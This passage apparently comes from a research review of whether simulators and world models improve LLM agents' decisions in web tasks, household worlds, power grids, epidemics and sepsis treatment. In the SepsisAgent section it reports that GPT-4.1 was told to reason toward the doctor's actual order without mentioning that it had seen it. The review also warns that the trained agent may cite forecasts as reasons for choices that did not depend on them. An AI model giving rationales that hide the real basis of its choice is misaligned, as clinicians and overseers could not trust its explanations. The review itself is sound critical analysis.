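The models identified the flaw in 1,238 responses but still chose the wrong design in 319 of them. They kept a bad recommendation in 190 of those responses, abandoned a good one in 102, and replaced a bad one with another wrong design in the other 27.

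In the network example, GPT-6.1 Sol found the missing shared connection, estimated that the true time on the first workload was about 3.03 seconds, and correctly kept the recommendation. Gemini 3.8 Flash found the same flaw but switched designs because of "severe contention", without estimating the size of the effect. On the second workload, Gemini estimated the effect at about 2.02 seconds and chose correctly.

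Asking models to inspect the simulator mostly made them less likely to accept its recommendations, good or bad. When told to check the code against the description of the system, GPT-5.6 Sol found the flaw in 166 of 174 responses, up from 112 without the instruction. It corrected more bad recommendations (59 of 87, up from 34) but kept fewer good ones (60, down from 76). GPT-5.6 Luna also found more flaws but made slightly fewer correct choices overall.

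Models did better in two small follow-up tests where Hwang and colleagues gave them a more specific instruction. It asked them to consider whether a flaw affects all the designs equally and whether there is evidence that it overturns the leader's advantage, which is close to checking eA − eB against the gap. The models got both halves of a pair right in 74 of 120 attempts, compared with 61 under the ordinary review. Most of the gain came from cases where they no longer abandoned a good recommendation.

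The flawed forecasts could also lead a model to choose the wrong answer. On problems where the altered simulator recommended the wrong option, GPT-5.6 Sol chose that option 31 times out of 87 when it had the code and settings but no forecasts, and 59 times when it also had the forecasts. GPT-6.1 Sol chose it three times in each condition, although its overall accuracy fell from 89% to 79% with the forecasts.

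These results come from one field and seven deliberate alterations, and the original simulator defined the right answer. A sepsis world model would be harder to judge. Its errors lie in thousands of learned numbers instead of a readable line of code, and no complete description of a patient exists to check them against. A language model would have to rely on medical knowledge to notice, for example, that the forecasts understate the harm of high doses but not of low ones.

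### Comparing simulators that disagree

When several simulators of the same situation exist, differences between their forecasts can reveal which assumptions matter. *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (Yang, Li and Rodríguez, 2026) introduces MechSim, a system that helps language models use these differences. MechSim lists each simulator's assumptions and maps how its variables affect one another. It also reruns the simulator with different parameters or assumptions to see how much the result changes. A language model then writes a recommendation, which MechSim checks against the map, the new runs and published research.

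The tests covered COVID-19, measles and supply chains. The six COVID-19 simulators ranged from one that divides people only into susceptible, infected and recovered to others that add hospital stays, quarantine or deaths. In the first task, a language model ranked six to nine policies, and the researchers compared its ranking with the results of a more detailed simulator. In the second, the model chose which simulator would forecast future data best. The researchers scored it by how much more error its chosen simulator made than the best choice in hindsight.

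The table compares MechSim with the best of three other reasoning methods, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The units of forecasting error differ between domains.

| | Good policies in the top three, MechSim (%) | Best other method (%) | Extra forecasting error, MechSim | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 82 | 71 | 2.04 | 2.59 |
| Supply chains | 90 | 82 | 4.25 | 5.42 |
| Measles | 61 | 72 | 1.69 | 1.93 |

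Results with DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B were similar. Across the three models, MechSim scored best on 31 of 36 measures of policy choice, and scored best or tied for best on 16 of 18 measures of simulator choice.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well language models recognise a harmful flaw. The scores average over many situations, so a method could do well by recommending policies that usually work. All four methods received the same simulation results, and none was tested without them, so the experiment can't show whether access to the simulators helped. MechSim's additional runs and literature search may also explain some of its advantage.

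For forecasting, the main comparison omits an obvious baseline, which is picking the simulator with the lowest error so far. That rule requires no understanding of epidemics or supply chains. If it chose as well as MechSim, reasoning about assumptions would not have improved the choice of simulator.

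## What a simulation adds to what the model knows

A forecast can improve a model's choice only if it contains information the model lacks or isn't using. Even a perfectly accurate simulator doesn't help if the model would have made the same choice without it. This problem is worst in self-simulation, where the same language model writes the forecasts and makes the choice. Two well-known web agents work roughly this way, and both did better with simulation than without. A placebo-controlled experiment published in November 2026 suggests that such forecasts mostly repeat what the model already believes, although repeating it can still help over a long task.

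### When a forecast is worth having

Decision theorists measure the worth of a forecast y by how much it raises the expected result of the best choice:

value of y = E[max_a E(U | a, y)] − max_a E(U | a)

U is the result, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the first term, the chooser sees the forecast before picking an action a, and in the second it picks without the forecast.

Suppose an agent is looking for a watch and has time to search only one place. It knows there is a 60% chance the watch is in the drawer and a 40% chance it is on the shelf. Without a forecast, the agent searches the drawer and succeeds 60% of the time. An exact simulator that shows what is in the drawer raises its success rate to 100%, a gain of 40 percentage points.

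A model that writes its own forecast has only the same odds to work from. If it always writes the most likely outcome, it forecasts that the watch is in the drawer, searches there and succeeds 60% of the time, as before. If it forecasts the drawer 60% of the time and the shelf 40% of the time, and searches wherever the forecast puts the watch, its success rate falls to 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

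This calculation assumes that the chooser already uses everything it knows, but language models often don't. Gemma2 27B, for example, often worked out which button to press and then pressed another. Writing a forecast might help such a model by putting a neglected fact next to the action it concerns. The forecast would then work as a reminder, so it wouldn't have to be accurate.

### Two web agents

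*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced WebDreamer, the best-known case for self-simulation. At each step, GPT-4o proposes several actions on a web page and drops the irrelevant ones. It then describes what each remaining action would change and rates the imagined result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). A program averages several ratings per action and carries out the action with the highest average.

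The researchers also tried other models as the source of the forecasts. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on three sets of web tasks:

| Source of forecasts | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 21.0 | 31.0 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| Dreamer-7B | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |

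Across the three sets, the agent completed about 118 of 437 tasks with GPT-4o's forecasts, compared with 88 without any. This is more convincing than the most quoted result, the rise from 26% to 37%, which comes from 100 tasks and could be due to chance.

The agent without forecasts also skips the step of rating several actions, and that step might help by itself. Gu and colleagues tested this on the shopping tasks by having GPT-4o rate the actions without simulating them. This gave a small gain, much smaller than the full system's. But the full system's advantage was only about eight tasks out of 114, so the test can't precisely separate the effect of rating from the effect of simulating.

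Looking further ahead reduced the gain. When GPT-4o simulated two or three steps, its forecasts tended to include helpful next actions that the predicted page didn't offer. Every option then looked promising, so the forecasts no longer helped to choose between them.

In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) measured how much seeing the true outcomes of actions helps a model choose between them. They asked GPT-4o to pick the right action out of ten on a web page. It was correct 53% of the time when it saw only the current page, and 73% when it also saw the page each action would lead to.

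The models could not supply this information themselves. Four leading models of the time were asked which of two similar pages would follow a given action, and they were right 55% of the time on average, barely better than guessing.

The researchers therefore trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to forecast what would change on the page. They compared it with other arrangements on 200 tasks, with GPT-4o-mini proposing the actions and a separate trained model rating them:

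| Forecast given to the rating model | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0 |
| Written by GPT-4o-mini, without training | 17.5 |
| Written by the trained model, describing only the changes | 22.0 |
| Written by a model trained to reproduce the whole next page | 14.5 |

GPT-4o-mini's forecasts led to one fewer completed task than no forecasts. The trained model's forecasts led to eight more than no forecasts, which could also be chance. On the full set of 812 tasks, the complete system raised GPT-4o's success rate from 12.8% to 16.6%, but that comparison again includes the benefit of rating several actions.

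If the trained model did help, it was probably because it had learned from about 14,000 actions recorded on the same websites. Dreamer-7B learned similarly, from 3.1 million interactions recorded across the web. Both models could give the chooser information about how web pages behave that it might have lacked.

### Testing forecasts against placebos

Removing the simulation also removes a piece of text about each action, and that text might help regardless of what it predicts. In *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) separated the effect of the forecast's content from the effect of having extra text by replacing the forecast with placebos.

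The study uses 1,590 decisions from ALFWorld, a text-based household world where an agent might have to clean a mug and put it in the coffee machine. Each decision offers four actions. One comes from a conventional planning program that knows where everything is, two are other possible actions, and one is impossible in the current situation, such as taking an object from a table in another part of the room.

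The planning program also calculates the shortest way to finish the task after each action, so every choice has an exact grade. Picking at random would be right about 26% of the time.

The language model rates each action separately from 1 to 9, with a short note beside it. The rating that counts is the average over the model's probabilities for the nine digits:

s = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + … + 9·p(9)

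The program chooses the action with the highest s. Everything stays the same between conditions except the note. These are the percentages of correct choices:

| Note beside each action | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Empty sentence of the same length as the forecast | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| The purpose of the action, with no forecast | 69.6 | 86.4 | 87.0 |
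| The model's own forecast | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| The model's own forecast for a different action | 62.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| True outcome | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| True outcome of a different action | 56.2 | 74.5 | 74.2 |
| True outcome, with success and failure reversed | 57.9 | 77.8 | 75.5 |

Giving the models true outcomes raised their accuracy by 8 to 11 points. Giving them their own forecasts changed it by at most 1.2 points, which could be chance, and helped no more than a meaningless sentence of the same length.

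The models did use the notes, since shuffled and reversed notes made their choices much worse. With reversed outcomes, Qwen chose an impossible action 12.4% of the time, up from 3.7% with no note. So when self-simulation made no difference, the reason was the content of the forecasts.

One of Llama's decisions shows how a model's own forecast can make its choice worse. The agent has to look at a CD under a lamp, and it is standing at the bin where it has just seen the CD. Without notes on what each action would do, Llama rates taking the CD at 7.34 and going to the bin at 6.82. Its forecast for going to the bin describes arriving there and seeing the CD. With that forecast as the note, the rating for going to the bin rises to 7.47, making it the highest-rated action. The move actually does nothing, because the agent is already there, and when the note gives that outcome, the rating drops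 to 5.04.

The result for Gemma depends on the format of the question. When Gemma saw all four actions at once and named the best, it was right only 63.6% of the time without notes. Its own forecasts raised this to 69.2%, and the placebo of empty sentences raised it to 70.3%, so the improvement with forecasts is not evidence that simulation helped.

### What the models already knew

The most important fact in most forecasts was whether the action would work. Llama described 86% of the impossible actions as succeeding. When Chen and Chen corrected only this part of its forecasts, its accuracy was 5.2 points higher than with no notes. Llama's own forecasts couldn't provide this information because Llama didn't have it.

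Qwen and Gemma were much better forecasters, and described only about a quarter of the impossible actions as succeeding. But they rarely chose impossible actions, and their correct forecasts came mostly where they weren't needed. They forecast the failure in more than 80% of the decisions where they had already ranked the impossible action last, and in only 62% of the others.

None of the three models could work out some of the most valuable information, which was what they would find in a new place. Reasoning cannot establish which drawer holds a watch, for example. In 572 of the decisions, the best action was to look somewhere new. True outcomes raised accuracy by 18 to 21 points in these cases because they showed what was there, while the models' own forecasts changed it by between −3.0 and +2.1 points.

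A language model may have learned the average effect of a vasopressor from its training, but the effect on one patient also depends on facts about that patient that no textbook contains. A sepsis simulator could add information the language model lacks if it had learned to infer those facts from the patient's recent history.

Forecasts from a stronger model can also supply knowledge that the deciding model lacks. With Qwen's forecasts, Llama's accuracy rose from 67.7% to 72.6%, and its rate of choosing impossible actions fell from 20.7% to 12.5%. The same forecasts didn't help Gemma, which was already about as good as Qwen. Llama's forecasts lowered Qwen's accuracy by 3.3 points and Gemma's by 2.5. WebDreamer's results fit this pattern only loosely, since forecasts from the small Qwen2-VL-7B made GPT-4o slightly worse on two sets of tasks but better on the third.

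Borrowed forecasts have limited practical use, though. Qwen chose correctly 85.3% of the time without any notes, so anyone who can run Qwen would do better to let it make the decision than to pass its forecasts to Llama.

### Why self-simulation can help over a whole task

The results over complete tasks seem to contradict those for single decisions. Chen and Chen ran Qwen and Gemma on 134 household tasks with a limit of 40 steps. At each step the model proposed up to four actions of its own, and the program chose among them by rating, as before.

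| | Qwen: tasks solved (%) | Qwen: average steps | Gemma: tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, no rating | 74.6 | 17.4 | 77.6 |
| Rating without notes | 81.3 | 17.3 | 70.9 |
| Purpose of each action | 86.6 | 15.8 | 73.9 |
| What the agent last saw there | 87.3 | 14.7 | 72.4 |
| Own forecasts | 90.3 | 13.7 | 76.9 |
| Own forecasts, shuffled between actions | 76.1 | 20.8 | – |
| True outcomes | 88.8 | 12.7 | 77.6 |

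Qwen solved 121 tasks when it rated actions with notes giving its own forecasts and 109 when it rated them without notes, a gain of 9.0 points (95% interval 3.7 to 14.2). With notes giving the true outcomes, it solved 119. Its forecasts therefore seem to have been as useful as the true outcomes, although the true outcomes led to slightly faster solutions.

Yet most of Qwen's forecasts were wrong. When it went somewhere new because its forecast placed the target object there, the object was there 32% of the time. That is twice the 16% rate for first visits without notes, so the forecasts contained sensible guesses about where things are usually kept.

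In one task, Qwen had to find a watch and put it in a safe. Without notes, it visited shelves 1 to 12, opened two cabinets and the safe, and then revisited all twelve shelves until it ran out of steps. With forecasts, it imagined watches on an armchair and a dresser. It looked at the armchair and several other places, found the watch in a drawer and finished in 16 steps. Only the dresser guess was correct, and Qwen never went there, but guessing had kept it away from the shelves.

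Chen and Chen attribute the apparent contradiction to the length of the record. Early in a task, the model can easily use everything it has seen to make a single decision. Later, if an action such as "go to shelf 3" comes without a note, the model has to search a long history for what it saw there. A note that only repeated the agent's last observation of a place, without predicting anything, gave 6.0 of the 9.0 points, though it had not helped in single decisions.

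Part of this may have a simpler explanation. The prompt for rating an action includes only the last ten steps, so by the time Qwen went back to the first shelf, its earlier visit was no longer included. If the recalled notes draw on the agent's whole history, as their description suggests, they restored facts that had dropped out of the prompt. Much less history had dropped out in the single decisions, half of which came at step 3 or earlier. A longer prompt might therefore provide much of the same benefit.

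Qwen wrote its own forecasts from the same ten-step record, so they can't have recovered anything older. Their benefit must come from recent memories, guesses about likely places, or both. Each forecast also had to be about the right action, since Qwen did worse with shuffled forecasts than with no notes.

Gemma's results are much less favourable to self-simulation. Rating without notes lowered its score by 6.7 points compared with carrying out its first choice, and adding forecasts then raised it by 6.0. Gemma solved 103 tasks with forecasts and 104 with its first choice, so the whole procedure gained nothing. WebDreamer's main comparison is with a simple agent of this kind. For Qwen, the same comparison would show a gain of 21 tasks, nine of which came from rating alone.

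The experiment covers one household world and three open models, and each model gave its rating as a single digit without reasoning first. A model that reasons at length may already recall what it has seen, leaving less for a separate forecast to add. A separate simulator can still help newer models. In the driving study by Hu and colleagues, two of them did better with the simulator's forecasts than with their own.

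### Where a separate simulator helped

Some of the clearest cases of a simulator supplying what a model lacks come from engineering. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) first tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 without a simulator, asking them to calculate how much power would flow through each line of a standard test network. Their average error was 2 to 5 megawatts per line in a network with 14 connection points, and 54 to 99 megawatts in one with 118. The answer follows from known equations, but solving them takes far more arithmetic than the models did reliably.

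The same work then tested whether a simulator improves decisions. GPT-4o had to repair faults, such as a disconnected line or a voltage outside the safe range, in 13 scenarios for each of three networks. It completely repaired 17 of the 39 cases with the simulator and 3 without it. The number of problems, such as overloaded lines, fell from 497 to 237 with the simulator and to 475 without it.

In one example, a power line is out of service and the voltage is too high at two points. The agent lowers the settings of two generators, runs the simulator again and finds no remaining problems. The simulator shows directly whether the repair worked, so the agent doesn't need to estimate any long-term value.

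But the comparison exaggerates the value of the forecasts. The model without the simulator had to propose its repair in a single attempt, while the model with it could try, check and revise for up to 50 rounds. Some of the gain would probably remain if the first model could also submit several repairs without seeing any results. Still, a large part of a simulator's value is that it lets an operator try repairs safely, since they can't experiment freely on a live grid.

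In *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models*, Xia, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulator of crystallisation, a step in making many drugs. The system changes one setting at a time, such as the cooling rate, and compares the result with the current process. Two specialists rated its advice on five tasks. The advice averaged 4.1 out of 5 for correctness with the simulator and below 3 without it.

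In one published example, the simulator gives GPT-4o new information that reverses its advice. An engineer wants larger crystals, with a median size of 50 micrometres. Without the simulator, GPT-4o suggests slowing the cooling from 5.25 to about 3 °C per hour. The simulator forecasts larger crystals at 5.25 than at 3, so the full system recommends cooling faster than 5.25 °C per hour.

The advice is still incomplete, because the system doesn't give a new cooling rate or report testing one above 5.25. The evaluation is also incomplete, because the specialists judged whether the answers agreed with their experience and seemed useful, but nobody checked whether the recommended settings produced the desired crystals. The specialists also reviewed the full reasoning, so they could probably tell which answers had used the simulator.

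Xia and colleagues also count vague words, which fell from 51 to 14 per thousand with the simulator. But a wrong simulator could make a model's language just as definite.

*EpiWorld* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests a less direct use of simulation. A language model chooses public-health measures for US states during an epidemic. After a batch of simulated epidemics, a review step checks for mistakes, such as acting too late, and stores them as short lessons. These lessons later adjust the estimates the language model receives, such as how much a stricter measure would achieve.

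Every version of the system was built around the world model, so the study can show the effect of the lessons but not of access itself. Adding the lessons and a set of standard epidemiological tools reduced hospital admissions by about 16% on average across six language models, while adding the tools alone gave no consistent improvement. The reduction ranged from 30% for GPT-4o to 1% for GPT-5, even though GPT-5 started with the most admissions and so had the most room to improve.

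These figures come from simulation, but the advantage also held in the separate simulator that had produced the world model's training data. Compared with a reference policy, the system reduced admissions there by 25.5% with the lessons and by 18.3% with the language model alone.

Lessons from one epidemic made results worse when applied to a different one. During the Omicron wave of COVID-19, stricter measures brought little extra benefit, and the lessons from that wave accurately reflected this. When Memon and colleagues applied the same lessons to a first wave, in which nobody had immunity, the system reacted too weakly and its results were 12.1% worse than without the lessons.

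There is little direct evidence yet on using a simulator to choose insulin doses, though it seems a natural use for one. *DiabAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) put Claude Opus 5.5 in charge of insulin pumps for simulated people with type 1 diabetes. The agent scored 73.5 out of 100 for glucose control, against 71.2 for OpenAPS, an open-source control program. The simulator served only as the patient, so the agent could not run it to test a dose. Control improved when the agent received reports about meals and other events, or notes on how the same person had responded before. In the cases tested, this extra context could help more than letting the agent decide more often.

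A learned glucose simulator could easily make dosing worse. *From Prediction to Practice* (2026) tested how well forecasting models rank the effects of different changes to a person's background insulin, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the correct order and −1 for the exact reverse. On forecasts 30 minutes ahead, all five models that responded to the dose scored between −0.66 and −0.84. One was a GRU, the same type of network as the sepsis world model.

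Confounding is a likely reason, since people take more insulin when their glucose is high. A language model that relied on these forecasts would be in much the same position as Qwen when it was given reversed outcomes.

### What the successful uses have in common

In the successful cases, the simulator calculated something the language model could not reliably work out itself, such as the flow of power through a damaged network or the traffic later in the day. This was also true in Hwang and colleagues' tests on computer systems, where even a flawed simulator was much better than none. The same could explain o3's apparent gains in the sepsis study, if the simulator had learned something real about how patients respond.

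The forecasts also covered the result that mattered. The grid forecasts showed whether a repair removed the faults, and the driving simulator followed each plan to the end of the day. The household decisions are a partial exception because a true outcome describes only the next step. But that step often showed whether an action was possible or where the object was, which was enough to settle the choice. The four-hour sepsis forecasts did not cover the result that mattered.

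The scoring may overstate many of these successes. GPT-4o tested its grid repairs with the same program that determined whether they had worked. In the computer-systems tests, the original version of the simulator defined the right answer. These setups guarantee that the simulator's information is relevant to the score, which isn't guaranteed when the simulator is a network trained on hospital records.

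Few of the studies include a placebo, although adding one would be easy. In the sepsis study, researchers could swap the forecasts between the candidate doses before showing them to o3. If o3 prescribed just as well with the swapped forecasts, its gains would have to come from something other than the forecasts' content, such as the extra time spent comparing treatments. Researchers could get a first answer by comparing rates of extreme overdosing, which doesn't require estimating survival.

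## Training and designing agents to use simulators

Wu and colleagues concluded from their access experiment that a language model has to learn how to use a simulator, so they trained a model, SepsisAgent, to do so. It beat the untrained language models on every measure, but the study doesn't show that it did so because it had learned to use the simulator. Other researchers have instead changed the system around the model by filtering the simulator's forecasts, adjusting how far ahead it forecasts, or having a separate program check the model's choices.

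### How SepsisAgent learned

SepsisAgent began as Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Its training had three stages.

The first used about 100,000 written examples, with answers by GPT-4.1. Each answer assesses a patient, predicts whether the patient will die in hospital and whether they will need a vasopressor within 24 hours, and then chooses a treatment. GPT-4.1 was given the guideline rules and the treatment the doctor had actually given, and was told to reason towards that treatment, "though do not mention you saw the reference".

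The second stage used about 1,000 examples of the full procedure. In each, GPT-4.1 proposed treatments, requested forecasts from the world model, discussed them and wrote a final order, which again had to match the doctor's. These examples show how to request and discuss forecasts. But the forecasts could not affect the final order, so the model trained on these examples may have learned to cite forecasts as reasons for a choice that didn't depend on them.

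In the third stage, the agent treated simulated patients. It started from about 3,000 records and chose a dose at each step, and the world model supplied the patient's next condition. At the end of each run, the agent received a total reward:

R = outcome + Σt r(st, st+1) − penalties

- The outcome is +15 if the patient survives and −15 if they die.
- Each step earns −2·tanh(change in lactate), so a fall in lactate is good.
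- Each step also earns −0.125 times the change in SOFA score, and loses 0.025 if the score is above zero and hasn't changed.
- Breaking the guideline rules costs 10 points.
- Querying the world model repeatedly without reaching a decision costs 5.

The program then divides the total by 10 and limits it to between −2 and 2.

These weights imply some odd priorities. Before the limit applies, breaking the guideline rules lowers the reward as much as a rise of 33 percentage points in the risk of death (10/30). A SOFA score that climbs from 0 to its maximum of 24 lowers it by only 3 points. The lactate term can also reward the agent for no net improvement. If lactate jumps by 3 in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next three, it is back where it started, but the agent has gained about 2.6 points because tanh shrinks large changes more than small ones.

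The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the agent attempt the same case several times. It compares each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely. Suppose three of four attempts end in survival and one in death, with rewards of 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and −1.5. Each attempt's advantage is its reward's distance from the average, measured in standard deviations. This is 0.58 for each survivor and −1.73 for the death, so the agent learns mainly to avoid what it did in the fatal attempt.

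If all four simulated patients survive, the attempts differ only in lactate, SOFA and rule-breaking. Dividing these differences by their small standard deviation makes them count as much as a death does in another group. So for patients who would survive under any reasonable treatment, the agent learns mostly to lower lactate. That could be why SepsisAgent gave the lactate forecast as a reason for ordering so much fluid.

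The agent's treatments are not given to real patients, so the world model must also simulate the outcome. If it underestimates the danger of some treatment, an agent trained this way will tend to find that treatment and learn to choose it more often.

### What each stage changed

Wu and colleagues tested the model after each stage. The last two columns show how well it forecasts without the simulator, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve. This score, out of 100, is high when the patients the model rates as most at risk are those who die or need the drug.

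| | DR | WIS | WPDIS | Guideline adherence (%) | Unsafe doses (%) | Forecasting death | Forecasting vasopressor need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.79 | 7.34 | 18.76 | 78.00 | 2.75 | 45.0 | 61.7 |
| After forecasts and guidelines | 9.21 | 7.17 | 19.56 | 88.01 | 1.09 | 50.3 | 65.1 |
| After imitation | 8.99 | 6.81 | 19.61 | 96.89 | 0.51 | 46.6 | 63.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 10.01 | 11.14 | 23.40 | 97.95 | 0.22 | 53.5 | 68.8 |

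In a test set of about 8,400 decisions, the number of unsafe doses fell from about 230 to 92 after the first stage of training, then to 43 and 18 after the next two. Two thirds of the total reduction therefore came before the model had practiced with the simulator. Nearly all the rise in guideline adherence came before reinforcement learning.

Wu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement in estimated patient outcomes. The WIS and WPDIS scores support this, but on DR the first stage added more (1.42 points) than the last (1.02).

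The scores after the second stage are hard to explain. By then the model had been trained twice to give the doctors' orders. A perfect copy of the doctors would score 5.06 on DR and 10.82 on WPDIS, but the model scored 8.99 and 19.61. Either the model still copied the doctors poorly, or these scores are as unreliable as the earlier analysis suggests.

### Did practice with the simulator make the difference?

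The first row of the table is for a model working alone, whereas SepsisAgent has the simulator and a prompt containing the guideline rules. The difference between the first and last rows therefore combines the effects of training, the simulator and the rules. Comparing SepsisAgent with an untrained Qwen3-4B that has the simulator and rules would isolate the effect of training, but Wu and colleagues don't report that comparison. For GPT-4.1-mini, the simulator and rules together raised adherence by 13 points without any training, so they could account for much of SepsisAgent's 20-point rise.

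Adherence is also a weak test of SepsisAgent because its training reward directly penalised rule-breaking. The unsafe-dose figures are better evidence because Wu and colleagues never used the definitions of an unsafe dose in training.

An untrained model, o3, also came close to SepsisAgent when given the simulator and guideline advice, so training isn't the only way to reach roughly this level. o3 scored 9.46 on DR, compared with 10.01 for SepsisAgent, and 96.9% on adherence, compared with 98.0%. Over the whole test, it gave about 20 extreme overdoses, compared with SepsisAgent's 12, and about 8 extreme underdoses, compared with 7.

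WD3QNE, a conventional reinforcement learning system with no language model, scored higher on WIS (12.07) and almost as high on WPDIS (23.20). But it followed the guidelines less often and gave extreme overdoses in 1.49% of decisions.

There is still a reasonable case for the training. With it, a very small model performed slightly better than o3, and much better than the untrained Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1-mini with the same help. A hospital could run such a model on its own computers, and each decision takes about six seconds. SepsisAgent also gave fewer unsafe doses than doctors (0.22% compared with 0.54%).

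Wu and colleagues also tested SepsisAgent on 2,862 stays from MIMIC-III, the older hospital database. It scored 10.08 on DR and 11.50 on WIS, both the highest of the systems tested and close to its earlier results. The AI Clinician's scores were much less stable. Its DR rose from 5.98 to 9.91, and its WIS fell from 9.94 to 6.39. WD3QNE scored higher than SepsisAgent on WPDIS, 18.67 to 16.22.

That stability counts in SepsisAgent's favour, but this test included no other language model, so we can't tell whether o3 with advice would have done as well. The test also reports no unsafe doses. Both databases come from the same Boston hospital and partly from the same years, so the result is only weak evidence of how the agent would do elsewhere.

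Wu and colleagues argue that the agent learned how patients change, and that this knowledge stays useful without the simulator. Their evidence is the gains in the two forecasting columns. The gains in the first stage are unsurprising, because that stage taught those two forecasts directly. The gains in the last stage are more interesting, because the agent was not rewarded for accurate forecasts. But Wu and colleagues report no treatment scores for the trained agent without the simulator. If it chose equally good treatments without forecasts, the simulator would be useful only for training, and hospitals wouldn't need to run it.

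### Does learning to forecast improve action?

Knowing what an action will do should help a model choose, but the two skills can come apart, as the grid-world results on planning showed. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) makes the case that training in one improves the other. In its method, RWML, the model first acts in an environment, which produces a record of situations, actions and results. It then practises forecasting those results:

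1. The model reads the history and an action, reasons about the effect, and writes what it expects to observe next.
2. A separate program converts the forecast and the real result into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how similar they are.
3. The model earns 1 if the two are similar enough and 0 otherwise, and GRPO strengthens the reasoning that led to good forecasts.

The model receives no feedback during this process on whether it completed a task. The table shows the effect on success in ALFWorld, the text-based household world, and in τ²-bench, where the model handles customer-service requests.

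| Training | ALFWorld (%) | τ²-bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Copying the real results word for word | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| RWML | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Rewards for completing tasks | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Copying, then rewards for completing tasks | 80.4 | 40.3 |
| RWML, then rewards for completing tasks | 87.9 | 43.7 |

Copying made the model worse at acting, even though it used the same records as RWML. The copied text included no reasoning, so the model may have lost some of its ability to reason before answering. In ALFWorld, training with rewards for completing tasks helped far more than forecasting practice, but doing the practice before the reward training added another 7 points.

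These comparisons don't show that better forecasts caused the gains. RWML also gives the model practice at reasoning about the environment, which might help even if the forecasts were wrong. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* They trained Qwen2.5-7B with the same procedure and three kinds of reward. The first rewarded the model for matching the real next observation, the second rewarded it for matching an observation from a different moment in the records, and the third was set by a simulated coin flip, regardless of what the model wrote.

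Each trained model then made 64 attempts at every ALFWorld task. In one set of tests the prompt listed the actions available at each step, and in another the model had to write its own.

| Reward in training | Correct forecasts (%) | First-attempt success, with list (%) | Solved within 64 attempts, with list (%) | First-attempt success, no list (%) | Solved within 64 attempts, no list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
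| No training | 45.8 | 11.5 | 56.2 | 0.02 | 1.1 |
| Real observations | 57.0 | 37.3 | 83.9 | 9.0 | 52.9 |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3 | 34.6 | 83.2 | 14.5 | 70.8 |
| Coin flips | 52.8 | 30.4 | 87.2 | 14.3 | 74.1 |

Training on wrong observations made the model much worse at forecasting, but it kept 89% of the gain in first-attempt success on the tests with a list. A model trained on coin flips kept 73%. On the tests without a list, the model trained on real observations did worst of the three. Che and colleagues found a similar pattern in ScienceWorld, a text-based world of school science, although no version succeeded on more than 2% of first attempts.

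Much of the improvement came from making fewer basic errors. On the tests with a list, the untrained model failed in 63% of its steps to produce an action the environment could carry out, and it went in circles in a quarter of them. After coin-flip training, those figures fell to about 20% and 2%. Che and colleagues don't explain how a random reward achieves this. One possibility is that details of the training algorithm strengthen whatever the model already does most often.

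Correct information still helped on the first attempt. When given a list of actions, the model trained on real observations beat the coin-flip version by 7 percentage points. Che and colleagues also shuffled the scores among the model's forecasts for the same situation, so that a good forecast might receive a bad forecast's score, and first-attempt success fell from 37.3% to 28.4%. The coin-flip version caught up only over many attempts, which is of little use in medicine because a patient can't be treated 64 times from the same starting point.

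The audit appears to include only one training run per condition, so the 2.75-point difference between real and mismatched observations could be chance. It also didn't add a later stage of training with rewards for completing tasks, which is where RWML had its best results, and it tested only two models, both from the Qwen2.5 family. Che and colleagues also mention contrary evidence from a study of Rubik's cubes, in which models that represented the cube's state more accurately gained more from later training.

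The researchers then trained an agent for web tasks with coin flips alone. It solved 80 of 201 tasks within 64 attempts, up from 70, but its first-attempt success rate rose only from 11.5% to 12.7%. No version learned from real web pages, so this experiment can't show what correct forecasts would have added.

The audit doesn't apply directly to SepsisAgent, whose last training stage rewarded treatment outcomes instead of forecasts. But Wu and colleagues could easily add a similar control by repeating that stage, using a coin flip to decide which simulated patients survive. If the scores rose just as much, the agent's improvement would depend little on what it had learned about patients from the world model.

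### Withholding doubtful forecasts

Training is expensive, and users can't retrain most commercial models themselves. A cheaper option is to leave the model alone and show it only the forecasts that are likely to be right. WorldEvolver, the system by Zhang and colleagues whose forecasts were far more accurate than its rivals', works this way:

1. The agent drafts an action.
2. The world model, which is the same language model with a different prompt, looks up the five most similar actions it has seen and what followed them. It also reads a list of rules learned from earlier mistakes, such as "Examining an object does not move it."
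3. It writes a forecast, and the program calculates its confidence.
4. If the confidence passes a threshold, the agent sees the forecast and may change its action. Otherwise it sees nothing.
5. After the agent acts, the program stores the real result. If the forecast was wrong, the language model may write a new rule.

Confidence here is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each of the n pieces of text in its forecast:

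q = exp[(1/n) · Σ log p(yi)]

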